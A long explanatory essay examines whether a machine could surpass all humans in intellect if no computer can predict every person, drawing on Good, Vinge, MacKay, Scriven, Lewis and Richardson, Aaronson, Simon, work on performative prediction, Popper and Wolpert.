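# Whether a machine could surpass all humans in intellect if it cannot predict every person

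## The argument and its two premises

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines exceed all human intellect and keep improving themselves. Most arguments against it concern how hard such machines would be to build, or how fast they could improve. One argument instead rests on two premises about predicting human behaviour. The first is that a machine that surpassed everyone in intellect could model and predict everyone. The second is that no computer can do this. The conclusion is that no machine will ever surpass everyone, so the singularity will not happen.

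The idea of such a machine goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine would design a better one than its makers could, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Later writers mostly use the term "superintelligence" for a system whose intellect far exceeds that of the most capable humans in practically every field. Good's definition compares the machine with the best individual in each activity, not with the average person or with humanity working together.

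The word "singularity" became popular largely because of the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and used the word for the point at which "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought superhuman intellect was the essence of the singularity, and that without it fast technical progress would bring only a glut of riches. He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so together with its users, an interface so intimate that its user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. An argument about what computers cannot predict does not apply to biological improvement unless enhanced people have the same limit.

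No canonical text seems to state the whole argument from prediction, so the numbered version below reconstructs it from parts published separately. The closest published version is in *Will AI take over?*, a popular article in The Conversation. It reports the argument that an indefinitely growing intelligence would, by definition, have to predict the future accurately, and that quantum randomness may make this impossible. That version concerns the future in general, not people in particular. The article also raises the doubt that events might only appear random because of human ignorance, in which case a greater intellect could predict what looks random to humans.

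1. A machine that surpassed all humans in intellect would be able to predict every human's behaviour. (Call this the requirement premise.)
2. No computer can model and predict all people. (The limit premise.)
3. So no computer will surpass all humans in intellect.
4. A technological singularity requires a computer that surpasses all humans in intellect.
5. So no technological singularity will occur.

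The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. Let S(x) mean that computer x surpasses all humans, and P(x) that x can predict them all. Step 1 is that S(x) implies P(x), and step 2 is that P(x) is false for every x. It follows that S(x) is false for every x, which is step 3. Similarly, if every licensed driver has passed a test and nobody in the room has passed one, then nobody in the room is a licensed driver.

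Step 4 is close to a definition, since the machines in question are computers, but it holds in only one direction. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expects machines to reach superhuman intelligence but doubts that runaway exponential growth would follow, so he rejects step 3 while thinking step 5 probably true on other grounds. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, likewise uses separate terms for superhuman intelligence, a rapid rise far beyond the human level, and infinite intelligence in finite time. Refuting the argument, which depends on steps 1 and 2, would therefore leave the singularity an open question.

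### What the premises claim

Good's definition gives the requirement premise its most direct support, but it does not establish that an ultraintelligent machine could predict every person. By that definition, the machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, which includes predicting what people will do. But the best human judge of character is often wrong, so a machine could be right far more often than that judge and still fail with a great many people.

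A defender can try to close the gap by defining intellect as the power to predict. Several authors come close to this view. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, treats a more intelligent agent as one "better able to predict the future", foresee the effects of its actions and choose those that serve its goals. Vinge wrote that humans have an advantage over natural selection because they can run "what if's" in their heads, and he expected machines to run them much faster. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, quote an extreme case from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force and every position in nature, and for which nothing, past or future, would be uncertain.

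But the first two of these offer only a comparison, that more intellect goes with better prediction. Laplace's intellect does predict everyone, but it is at the far end of the scale, and nobody has shown that a machine must get that far before it passes the cleverest human. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes a remark by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence that has the same problem. Lawrence argues that uncertainty accumulates as one looks ahead, that more computing power soon stops helping, and that there is probably a limit on how intelligent anything can be. Even if he is right, that limit could be far above human intelligence.

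A principle that sounds like the requirement premise is in fact its converse. LessWrong's *Singularity*, an entry in the reference pages of a discussion forum, attributes to Vinge the view that one must be at least as smart as an agent in order to predict it. That makes intellect necessary for prediction. The requirement premise makes superior intellect sufficient for prediction, and a person can consistently believe either one without the other. (Being taller than a shelf may be necessary for seeing what is on top of it. It is no help in the dark.)

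The limit premise (step 2) is also ambiguous, because of the word "all". Read literally, it is true if the best possible computer would fail to predict one person on one occasion, which is a modest claim and easy to believe. But step 1 must then make the implausibly strong claim that a machine which missed one act by one person would fail to surpass us. A defender who finds this absurd can weaken step 1, so that the machine need only predict most people fairly well. Step 2 must then say that no computer can do even that, which observation could refute.

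### Kinds of prediction

"Predict" can mean several different things, and the argument is valid only if the word means the same in both premises. Suppose a woman leaves her office every evening by one of two doors, and takes the left door on seven evenings out of ten.

An exact prediction says which single act a person will perform, for example that she will take the left door tonight. One evening is enough to check it. A probabilistic prediction gives each possible act a probability, say 70 per cent for the left door and 30 for the right. No single evening can refute it, so one judges it over many. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability of "left" and the outcome (1 if she went left, 0 if she went right); lower is better. If she goes left on 70 per cent of evenings, a forecaster who says 70 per cent every evening scores 0.21, one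 who says 50 per cent scores 0.25, and one who declares the left door certain scores 0.30. Someone who knows only her habit can therefore do no better than 70 per cent, and still cannot tell which evenings will be the exceptions.

A prediction can also be announced or sealed. If a colleague tells her at her desk that she will go left, the prediction is announced, and she can go along with it, ignore it, or go right out of contrariness. If the colleague writes it on a slip of paper and shows it to her only in the street, the prediction is sealed, and her reaction can no longer make it false. Some announced predictions are fixed points, meaning that they come true even after people have reacted to them, as when she hears "left" and then goes left. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes an imagined forecasting machine that could move towards fixed points merely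 through repeated use, since each new forecast takes account of how people responded to the last one.

A forecast can be exact or probabilistic, and either kind can be announced or sealed. The requirement premise (step 1) is most believable for probabilistic, sealed forecasts, because a machine abler than any of us ought to estimate people's habits better than we do. The limit premise (step 2) is most believable for exact, announced forecasts that must hold for everyone on every occasion. Someone who defends each premise using the forecasts that suit it best is using "predict" in two different senses, so step 3 does not follow.

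A forecaster can also sometimes know an outcome without knowing the actions that lead to it. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* uses the chess program Stockfish as its example. A weaker player cannot predict the program's next moves but can still be confident that it will win. Similarly, if both doors open on the same street, a friend waiting for the office worker at the corner does not need to predict which one she will use.

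### Predicting a person and behaving like one

Predicting a particular person and producing humanlike behaviour are different tasks, though people arguing about this subject often treat them as the same. Success or failure at one is poor evidence about the other.

Suppose an office worker picks the left door on 70 per cent of evenings, and a programmer writes a simulation of her that picks it at random at the same rate. Someone who watched both for a year, and looked only at how often each door opened, could not tell them apart. The simulation imitates her kind of behaviour perfectly but predicts her individual choices badly. The two would choose the same door on only 58 per cent of evenings (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while a forecaster who said "left" every time would be right on 70 per cent.

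Heninger and Johnson note that in chaotic systems, tiny uncertainties grow exponentially until they make any forecast useless. For relatively simple chaotic systems, nobody can predict exactly what will happen in the long run, but one can often predict the statistics of the motion and generate new examples that look like the original. In some chaotic systems, however, the statistics themselves shift unpredictably, so nobody can produce even a typical imitation. Heninger and Johnson leave open whether the human brain as a whole is like that.

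Predicting people can also demand more than behaving like them. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considers the task of predicting the next word of every text on the internet, scored by the probability the predictor gave to the actual word. Some text probably lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply. A predictor that reads from left to right sees each product first and has to factor it, which is much harder for large numbers. So a system could write text that passes for human and still be far from able to predict what people wrote.

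The distinction remains even if minds are computable. Hutter assumes that a sufficiently powerful theoretical computer could simulate everything in nature, including the human mind. If so, some possible program behaves just as the office worker's brain does, but it doesn't follow that anyone could measure her brain finely enough to start the program in the state she is in this evening. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers a similar question, whether there are scientific reasons why human minds "can't be casually treated as copyable computer programs". Such reasons would count against people's hopes of uploading themselves, but they would not obviously limit a machine whose intellect was never a copy of anybody's.

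### The positions

Supporters of the limit premise argue from self-reference, complexity or game theory. On self-reference, David Wolpert proved in *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II* that no physical computer is predictable to itself. Intuitively, a computer asked to predict the opposite of its own prediction cannot answer correctly. The theorem is about computers, and applying it to people requires a further step. On complexity, Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that no one can model a system like the human brain in a form that runs on a computer. They conclude directly from this that machines will never equal human intelligence, so they do not need the requirement premise. On game theory, Kuniavsky (2012), in *Mechanisms and Behavior Prediction*, constructs a pricing game between two sellers that has no equilibrium, meaning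 that whatever the two do, at least one would gain by doing something else. He infers that no finite procedure that people could fully know would predict behaviour in every game. His proof assumes that people always do what is best for them given what they know, which real people do not always do.

Other writers reject the requirement premise. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that intelligence consists in steering events towards what one wants, and that prediction is only one way to do that. People cope with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by preparing for whatever comes. A good pinball player keeps the ball where she can control it, so she has less need to predict its chaotic bounces.

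Others accept that prediction has limits for machines as well as people, but deny that these limits would keep machines below us. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* is an awkward case because it argues that vastly more computing power may bring only slightly better foresight, but concedes that a slight edge would be enough to dominate a stock market or take an accountant's job. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable to any intellect. They infer that a superintelligence might find it harder to manipulate us, but still expect that it could do far better than any human at many tasks.

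## Predicting people who learn what was predicted

The limit premise, that no computer can model and predict all people, is easiest to defend for people who hear the forecast before they act. Suppose the office worker with the two doors is a contrarian, whose rule is to do the opposite of whatever anyone predicts. The machine can announce only "left" or "right", and she makes either forecast false by taking the other door. Her rule has no fixed point, meaning no forecast that stays true once she has reacted to it.

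More information about her would not help the machine announce a correct prediction. Even with a perfect model of her rule, it would fail, because announcing "left" sends her right and announcing "right" sends her left. A faster computer would only switch between the two announcements faster. One such person is enough to make the limit premise true, if it is read literally.

### Allowing for the reaction in advance

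One reply is that a good forecaster would take her reaction into account beforehand. In "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice" (*Mind*, 1960), Donald MacKay, a British physicist who turned to studying the brain, explained why this may not work. He did not think that brains were exempt from physics. *Man as a Mechanism* (MacKay, 1960) is about how scientists can study the brain in the same way as the heart, lungs or kidneys. For the sake of argument, he assumed that any change in what a person believes goes with some change in her brain.

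Suppose that at five o'clock some scientists write a complete and accurate description of the office worker's brain, and deduce from it that she will go left at six. The deduction can be sound as long as she never sees the description. But if she reads the description and believes it, her brain changes, because she now has a belief she did not have at five. The description is then out of date, and she has no reason to trust what the scientists deduced from it.

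The scientists could try to correct for this by writing a description that would become accurate if she believed it. Sometimes such a description may exist. But it is false as things stand, and it stays false if she does not believe it, so she makes no mistake in rejecting it. MacKay concluded that no description of her coming choice has a claim on her assent regardless of what she thinks of it, even if an observer behind a window can predict the choice with certainty. (For a contrarian there is no corrected description at all, since believing "left" is what makes her go right.)

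That observer is a problem for anyone who uses MacKay's argument to support the limit premise, because he can keep predicting her as long as he doesn't tell her what he predicts.

### Working out the forecast unaided

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, tried to show that keeping a forecast secret does not always protect it. He began with forecasts that defeat themselves, such as the pollster George Gallup's "Dewey will win" (Thomas Dewey lost the American presidential election of 1948). He argued that such forecasts fail because people grasp them and have a motive to react, and that people can grasp a forecast without being told it. If an insurance agent looks at a motorist's accident record and refuses to cover him, the motorist can tell that the agent expects another accident, and may drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong.

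Scriven then considered a person who gets no hint and works out the forecast for herself. To prove it wrong, she must be able to take any of the available options. She must also know what information the forecaster has, and be able to work out whatever follows from it before she has to choose. Finally, she must value surprising the forecaster more than she values the difference between the best option and the worst. If the left door saves the office worker two minutes in the rain, she would have to be willing to spend more than two extra minutes in the rain to prove the forecaster wrong.

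Suppose the forecaster's information correctly implies that she will go left. She has the same information, so she works out that the forecaster will conclude "left", and she goes right. This contradicts the supposition, and the same reasoning applies to "right". The information therefore implies either a false forecast or no forecast at all. Scriven took this to be a deeper failure than the trouble with announcements: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

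Scriven answered several objections, some better than others. One objection is that a bystander can predict her easily, because she always does the opposite of what the forecaster concludes. Scriven replied that this forecast has almost no content when she has many options, such as "not door 37" in a building with a hundred doors. With two doors, however, ruling out one identifies the other. For that case, he argued that if she knows the bystander's information, she can defy the bystander too. But he conceded that she can defeat at most one fewer forecaster than she has options. If there are two doors, and one forecaster concludes "left" while another concludes "right", one of them will be correct whatever she does.

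Another objection is that real people do not reason perfectly. Scriven compared his theorem to the third law of thermodynamics, which says that nobody can reach absolute zero and remains interesting even though it practically never gets that cold. He added that if the person being predicted is likely to make mistakes, so is the forecaster, who will fail to make full use of his data. This reply is reasonable if the forecaster is also a person, but much less convincing if the forecaster is a machine that reasons better than any person.

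Scriven also imagined an instrument that predicts her correctly although nobody knows how it works. It can be right every time during a trial period. But once it has a good record, a forecaster can draw conclusions from its readings, and if she has those readings too, she can defy them. He thought that the instrument's success would then inevitably cause it to fail. This depends on her seeing the readings or being able to reproduce them, and the owner would presumably keep the instrument locked away from her.

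### Who has time to finish

The most troublesome condition for Scriven's argument is that the person being predicted can complete the forecaster's calculation before she has to choose. In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson accepted much of his reasoning. They agreed that the forecaster gains nothing by reversing his conclusion at the last moment, because she duplicates the reversal too and defies his final forecast. But they found that the proof relies on a hidden premise about how much calculation each side has to do.

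The forecaster has to work out what his subject will do, including any calculating she does, and she has to duplicate his calculation. So the more either of them calculates, the more the other has to. Suppose each needs one hour more of calculation than the other has. If she has ten hours, he can predict her with eleven. If he has eleven, she can duplicate his work with twelve. Whatever amount one of them has, some larger amount would be enough for the other, but they can't both have enough at once, because each would need more than the other has.

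Scriven's proof requires both the forecaster and the person he is predicting to finish their calculations. If he finishes and she does not, she never learns what to defy, and he predicts her correctly. If he runs out of time, he can only guess, but that shows only that this forecaster was inadequate. Their time requirements could in principle be compatible. If each needed ten hours plus half of the other's time, twenty hours apiece would be enough. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that the requirements are compatible, and thought the fact that Scriven's conclusion would follow was a convincing reason to believe that they are not. That last reason will not persuade someone who already thinks human beings are essentially unpredictable, but Scriven needed the premise that the requirements are compatible, and he gave no argument for it.

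Lewis and Richardson also considered a contrarian who can calculate for as long as she likes and puts off her choice until she has finished. No forecaster with a fixed limit on calculation could predict her. But if she may calculate without limit, so may the forecaster, and then (unless the requirements are compatible after all) each calculates forever to catch up with the other. Lewis and Richardson denied that endless calculation is possible even in principle, and an office worker who calculated forever would never choose a door.

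Lewis and Richardson granted that for any possible forecaster there is some possible contrarian whom it cannot predict, which looks useful to a defender of the limit premise. They denied that there is a single contrarian whom no possible forecaster can predict. The limit premise needs only something like the weaker claim, that for each computer there is somebody it cannot predict. But that somebody has to be an actual person, whereas Lewis and Richardson were talking about any calculator that could exist. The machine in the singularity argument is abler than every person, so in a contest of calculation the person will run out of time. She could defeat it by Scriven's method if she owned a computer about as powerful and knew what data the machine had about her. Without such a computer, she would have to reproduce the machine's calculation in her head, including its simulation of her own brain.

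### The sealed envelope

If the person being predicted cannot work out the forecast herself, sealing it is enough to stop her from defying it. Aaronson makes this point in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, where Alice predicts what Bob will do. Alice can put her forecast in an envelope that Bob opens only after he has acted. She can also use a cryptographic commitment, giving him the encrypted forecast beforehand and the key afterwards. Bob then knows that she did not change her answer, but he could not read it in time to defy it. Aaronson thinks that if Alice could reliably predict Bob this way, it would probably change his conception of himself as radically as if he had known the predictions in advance.

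According to Aaronson, Alice needs only a little more computing power than Bob has to predict him. He compares this to a result in the theory of computation, that a single program taking about n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps, where n is the size of the input. He thinks it is logically possible for one agent to predict another, and that the serious question is whether Alice could physically gather enough information about Bob.

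So the contrarian can defeat announced predictions and secret ones that she can reconstruct. Her success does not extend to sealed predictions in general. But a forecast stays sealed only until someone acts on it in a way that she can see, as Scriven's insurance agent did when he turned the motorist away. A machine whose forecasts influenced loans, prices or policing would constantly reveal some of them.

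### What the contrarian's success proves

A person who defies an announced prediction probably does not expose a gap in the forecaster's knowledge, because a device that cannot think can do the same. *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) describes a box with a green and a red button and a green and a red bulb, in which each button lights the bulb of the other colour. Suppose Laplace's demon, which knows everything including the box's wiring, has to indicate which bulb will light by pressing the button of the same colour. It cannot give a correct answer. A computer program a few lines long can also ask the user to predict whether it will output "true" or "false", and then output the opposite. Anyone who can read the program understands it completely, but still cannot enter a correct prediction.

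Syrakos also gives an algebraic version. Suppose x − 1 = 0, so x is 1. Now suppose the solver has to report the answer by writing it into the equation, which becomes x − 1 = r, where r is the reported value. The report is correct only if r equals x. Putting x in place of r gives x − 1 = x, or −1 = 0, so no report is correct. This happens because reporting an answer changes the equation, not because the original equation was hard to solve.

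On this view, the paradox shows only that a predictor cannot predict something while acting to falsify its own prediction. (Wolpert's theorems use a related trick on a computer that has to predict its own output.) Syrakos believes that people have a kind of free will that physical laws do not determine, and says he would have welcomed evidence for it, but he concludes that the paradox provides none.

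The machine's announcement is one of the causes of what the office worker does, just as pressing a button is one of the causes of which bulb lights up. This answers a defender of the limit premise who might object that she falsifies the forecast while the machine only makes it. If the machine does not have to announce a forecast that matches her choice, it can describe her behaviour without error: she goes right if she hears "left", left if she hears "right", and left on 70 per cent of evenings if she hears nothing. A cleverer machine would know nothing more about her behaviour at the doors, except perhaps on which evenings she will go right when she hears nothing.

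### Forecasts that come true after publication

Most people are not strict contrarians, and an announced forecast can often be right if it accounts for its own effect. Two papers showed this in 1954, several years before MacKay and Scriven wrote. Herbert Simon's "Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions" addressed the worry that publishing a poll changes how people vote and so makes the poll wrong. "The Predictability of Social Events", by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, covered public forecasts more generally.

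Suppose some voters like to help the underdog, so a candidate gets fewer votes when her published forecast is higher. If a pollster publishes a forecast that she will get a share p of the vote, she gets 0.6 − 0.3p. A forecast of 60 per cent will be wrong, because she will then get 0.6 − 0.18, or 42 per cent. The forecast is right if p = 0.6 − 0.3p, so 1.3p = 0.6 and p is about 0.462. If the pollster publishes 46.2 per cent, voters react to the forecast and she gets about 46.2 per cent.

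The pollster could find this number over a series of similar elections by publishing each result as the next forecast. Starting from a forecast of 60 per cent, the results would be 42, 47.4, about 45.8 and about 46.3, and would continue to approach 46.2.

This does not depend on the particular numbers. A graph can plot the resulting share against the published forecast, both from 0 to 100 per cent. A forecast comes true wherever the curve meets the diagonal on which the two are equal. The curve cannot start below the diagonal, because no share is less than 0, or end above it, because no share is more than 100 per cent. If the curve has no jumps, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. Simon, and Grunberg and Modigliani, relied on a general theorem of this kind, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. It guarantees that a correct public forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to know how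 people will react in order to find it.

A determined contrarian violates the requirement that there be no jumps. Suppose the office worker goes left if the machine tells her that the chance of her going left is below 50 per cent, and goes right otherwise. Any announcement below 50 per cent makes the true chance 100 per cent, and any other announcement makes it zero, so no announced probability is correct. Her curve runs along the top of the graph until 50 per cent, where it jumps to the bottom without touching the diagonal.

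If she hesitates at all when the forecast is near 50 per cent, the machine can announce a correct one. Suppose the chance of her going left falls steadily from 100 per cent when she hears a forecast of 45 per cent to zero when she hears 55 per cent. If she hears 50 per cent, the chance is 50 per cent. The forecast is then correct, but it doesn't help in guessing which door she will take.

Scriven anticipated the objection that contrarians cannot escape statistical forecasts. He answered that if the forecaster predicts that a contrarian will choose from a certain half of her options r per cent of the time, she can do so (100 − r) per cent of the time instead. But this rule also has a fixed point, because a forecast of 50 per cent leads her to choose from that half 50 per cent of the time. She could add a special rule for that one forecast, but then the curve relating her behaviour to the forecast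 would again have a jump in it.

A crowd of contrarians can also be easier to forecast than a single one. For example, each voter in a large electorate might have a personal threshold, and vote for a candidate exactly when her published forecast is below it. Each voter switches as abruptly as the office worker. But if the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, a forecast of 30 per cent leads 70 per cent to vote for her, and a forecast of 60 leads 40 per cent to do so. The total changes smoothly, and a forecast of 50 per cent comes true. Trial and error, with each result used as the next forecast, would not find it, since 60 leads to 40 and 40 leads back to 60, but a pollster who knew how the vote depends on the forecast could calculate it. This is a serious difficulty for someone who reads the limit premise as being about people in general, but it makes no difference to someone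 who reads it as being about exact predictions of individuals.

### Machines that change the people they predict

Machine-learning researchers now study the same problem under the name "performative prediction", after a 2020 paper of that title by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt. Ordinary machine learning looks for a model f that makes small errors on data from a fixed population, whereas in performative prediction the population depends on the model. If D(f) is how people behave once f is in use, and ℓ(f, z) is the model's error on a case z, then the performative risk of f is the average of ℓ(f, z) over cases drawn from D(f). A model is stable if no other model would do better on the population as it is after reacting to that model. A stable model is the counterpart of the pollster's 46.2 per cent. Repeatedly retraining on fresh data leads to a stable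 model if people's behaviour shifts mildly enough as the model changes and the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions.

A stable model is not necessarily the most accurate one available. Suppose a suggestible colleague of the office worker goes left with whatever probability the machine announces to him. If it announces 70 per cent, he goes left on 70 per cent of evenings, and the machine's Brier score is 0.21. If it announces 100 per cent, he goes left every evening, and its score is a perfect 0. Both forecasts match how often he goes left, but the second scores better because it makes him easier to predict.

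*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) extends this line of thought to systems that make many decisions over time among people and other machines, all of whom adapt. The paper calls a system "solipsistic" if it is built as though the world were a fixed source of data that does not react. One of its examples is car insurance that sets premiums by monitoring how people drive. Because the monitoring affects premiums, it can change how people drive, and the insurer then faces drivers who differ from those in its earlier data.

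Trivedi and colleagues' main theoretical claim is that systems which exploit patterns in people's past behaviour can undermine themselves. Let J_train be a system's performance on past data and J_deploy its performance once people have reacted to it. The system is self-undermining when the change that most quickly improves J_train makes J_deploy worse. The most important conditions they give for this are that people react strongly and that their reactions harm the system's performance. For example, when a search engine company changes how it ranks pages, people who want their pages ranked higher study the change and adapt to it.

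The assumption that people's reactions make them harder to predict does not always hold. The same paper reports an experiment in which predictive-text suggestions drew writers towards the suggested phrases and made their vocabulary less varied. Those writers adapted to a predictor by becoming more predictable, like the suggestible colleague. Whether adapting makes people harder to predict depends on what they want.

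Trivedi and colleagues address the objection that a sufficiently capable system would model the adaptation too. They argue that a system's model of other agents has to include those agents' models of the system, which include its models of them, and that any practical system must cut this regress short somewhere. They cite financial markets, where decades of better modelling have not produced reliable long-range forecasts, because traders act on any pattern they find and so remove it. They also cite epidemics, whose course changes when people hear the forecasts and take precautions.

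The regress is less of an obstacle than it looks, because the pollster can solve one equation instead of considering what voters will do about what she thinks they will do, and so on without end. Markets are hard to forecast partly because traders compete with rivals who have similar computers and data. Lewis and Richardson described this situation, in which neither side is far enough ahead to finish first. A machine far more able than everyone else might not be in that position.

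Trivedi and colleagues have a stronger argument, based on what they call novelty. The pollster needs to know the curve to solve her equation, and she can estimate it only because people have reacted to polls before. Nobody has data on how people will react to a kind of machine that has never existed. The machine could gather such data after its release, but people would keep changing while it did, partly in response to it. This limits announced predictions and any forecast that visibly affects people's lives, but the limit comes from missing evidence, unlike the contrarian's defiance, which was a problem of logic.

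Even so, Trivedi and colleagues do not deny that a superintelligence could exist. They describe, as a limiting case, an AI that can anticipate every sequence of events except those that reflect the response to its own release. They expect it to be bad at cooperating with us, but they still call it a superintelligence. Someone who accepted the requirement premise could not call it one.

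## Why a computer cannot fully predict itself

Predicting what people will do requires predicting what they react to, and many people now react to computers. Suppose the office worker asks a machine every evening which door to use, and usually follows its advice. To predict on Monday which door she will take on Friday, the machine must predict what it will advise on Friday. If enough people consult the machine, it has to predict its own future outputs in order to predict everyone.

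A proof that no computer can predict itself would therefore support the limit premise. The proof would not depend on a contrarian, since the office worker here is trying to cooperate. Sealing the forecast would not avoid the limit, because the machine has to produce the forecast before anyone can seal it.

### Forecasts that arrive too late

The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave an early argument for this limit in "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics" (1950). He imagined a calculating machine that obeys classical physics, without quantum randomness, and asked whether it could predict its own state. A complete description of the machine at noon has to cover everything in its memory at noon, including the forecast, so everything the machine writes down adds to what it has to describe. Popper compared it to Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel,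 who takes so long to write up each day of his life that he keeps falling further behind. Popper concluded that the machine could not finish a forecast of its state at a given moment before that moment arrived.

Syrakos argues that a digital computer cannot fully predict itself. A computer can forecast the weather using a model far smaller than the atmosphere, because a few numbers can represent a large volume of air. It cannot simplify a model of itself in the same way, because a single bit can determine which instruction it carries out next. A model of the whole computer therefore needs as many bits as the computer has, which leaves none for other work. The model would also have to run faster than the computer running it.

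Syrakos also argues that a computer cannot predict itself because it would have to hold its entire future in a finite memory. Suppose that after t seconds of work the computer holds a forecast of its own state at time 2t. That state would include a forecast of its state at 4t, which would include one for 8t, and so on, so the first forecast would contain all the later ones.

A finite description can cover the whole future of a deterministic computer with N bits and no outside input, because the computer has at most 2^N possible states and must eventually repeat itself. A description can also be shorter than the thing it describes. For example, programmers sometimes write programs that print their own complete text. Time is a more serious obstacle than the length of the description. If a machine simulates itself to find out what it will do, the simulated machine starts a simulation too, and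 the process never finishes unless the machine can find a shortcut.

The office worker reacts to only one word, "left" or "right", not to every bit in the machine's memory. The machine might be able to predict that word without fully predicting itself.

### Tomorrow's discoveries

Popper later argued, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly affects it and nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow. Anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today, with good grounds for believing it, would already have made it. According to *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999), Popper used the same idea against determinism, arguing that no one within the world could completely predict the growth of knowledge.

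Suppose the machine tries on Monday to predict what it will recommend on Friday. On Thursday it will work out a better method of forecasting rain, which will lead it to recommend the right door. If it could derive that method on Monday, it would already have it then. Otherwise, it may have no way of knowing on Monday what it will recommend.

The argument does not rule out predicting that a discovery will happen, or roughly when. It also does not apply to a forecaster who already knows what someone else is about to discover, as a teacher knows what her pupils will find when they finish an exercise. A machine ahead of everyone could know in the same way what all human researchers were about to discover, but it still could not state its own future discoveries in advance.

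### A program that reverses its forecast

Even a one-word output can be impossible to predict. Suppose a program P reads the text of any other program and always correctly predicts whether it will print "left" or "right". A programmer can then write a program C that gives its own text to P and prints the word P didn't predict. P is then wrong about C, so no program can do what P was supposed to do. If P and C are both parts of one machine, that machine cannot correctly predict its own output.

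Alan Turing used a related construction in 1936, in work that led to what computer scientists now call the halting problem. The problem is to decide, for any program, whether it will stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could always decide this. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H would be wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

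Syrakos doubts that the halting problem has much to do with predictability in the ordinary sense. Anyone can find out what a program does in its first trillion steps by running it that long, but no method can always determine whether it will ever do a particular thing, given unlimited time. For example, someone who simulated a man for a thousand years and never saw him start smoking still wouldn't know whether he would start later.

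He is right about the halting problem, but the proof about P and C does not depend on unlimited time. Suppose P always answers within a million steps. C runs P and then does a little more, so it finishes shortly after P does. A predictor that simulates programs for two million steps would get C right just by running it, though a programmer could then write a longer program to defeat that predictor. Although each predictor fails on some program, no program defeats every predictor, as Lewis and Richardson also found about contrarians. A predictor can still be right about every program that finishes within the number of steps it can simulate. This large class would include people if a fast enough machine had a good enough model of them.

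### Wolpert's theorems

David Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, proved similar results that apply to anything that answers questions, whether or not it runs programs. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), he starts from the set U of all possible histories of the universe. An "inference device" is a pair of functions on U. For each history u, X(u) is how someone has set the device up, which normally includes the question, and Y(u) is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. Let Γ(u) be the fact to be inferred, such as which door the office worker takes on Friday. The device infers Γ if, for each possible value γ of Γ, there is a setup x such that in every history with X(u) = x, the answer is yes exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

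This definition requires only that some setup of the device guarantees a correct answer. The device does not have to understand the question or reason well, and answers that are right by accident count. If a device fails such an easy test, improving its reasoning will not help.

Every device fails to infer at least one fact: its own answer. To infer it, the device would need a setup in which it correctly answers the question "Is your answer to this question no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong, because its answer is not no. If it answers no, it is also wrong, because its answer is no and it should have said yes. The proof assumes nothing about the laws of physics or the device's computing power, and it holds even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects. Adding a second machine to answer the question does not remove the limit, because the two machines together form a larger device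 that cannot infer its own answer.

But the failure can be very narrow. Suppose the office worker goes left whenever the machine's screen shows "yes" and right whenever it shows "no", whatever the question was. Then either answer to "Will she go left?" comes true, and either answer to "Will she go right?" turns out false. By Wolpert's definition the machine cannot infer which door she will take, but its owner could get a correct forecast every time by asking only about the left door.

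Wolpert's other main theorem is that two infallible prediction devices cannot exist together. In *New proof reveals fundamental limits of scientific knowledge*, Marshall (2018) explains this with two scientists, Alice and Bob, who have unlimited computing power. Suppose Bob has to predict whether Alice will answer yes, and Alice has to predict whether Bob will answer no. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they cannot both be right.

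The theorem assumes that setting up one device in a particular way never restricts how the other can be set up. Without this assumption, the two awkward questions might never come up together. Wolpert says that devices that meet this condition have "free will" in a limited sense, and jokingly calls the result a monotheism theorem, because at most one such device in a universe can infallibly predict all the others. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) also compares his results to the halting theorem.

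The theorem rules out mutual prediction but not one-way prediction. In *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part I*, Wolpert constructs a computer that can predict a second one, and then a further computer that can predict both. The theorem leaves open the possibility that a machine could predict every person on Earth, as long as none of them could predict it, so it gives little support to the limit premise.

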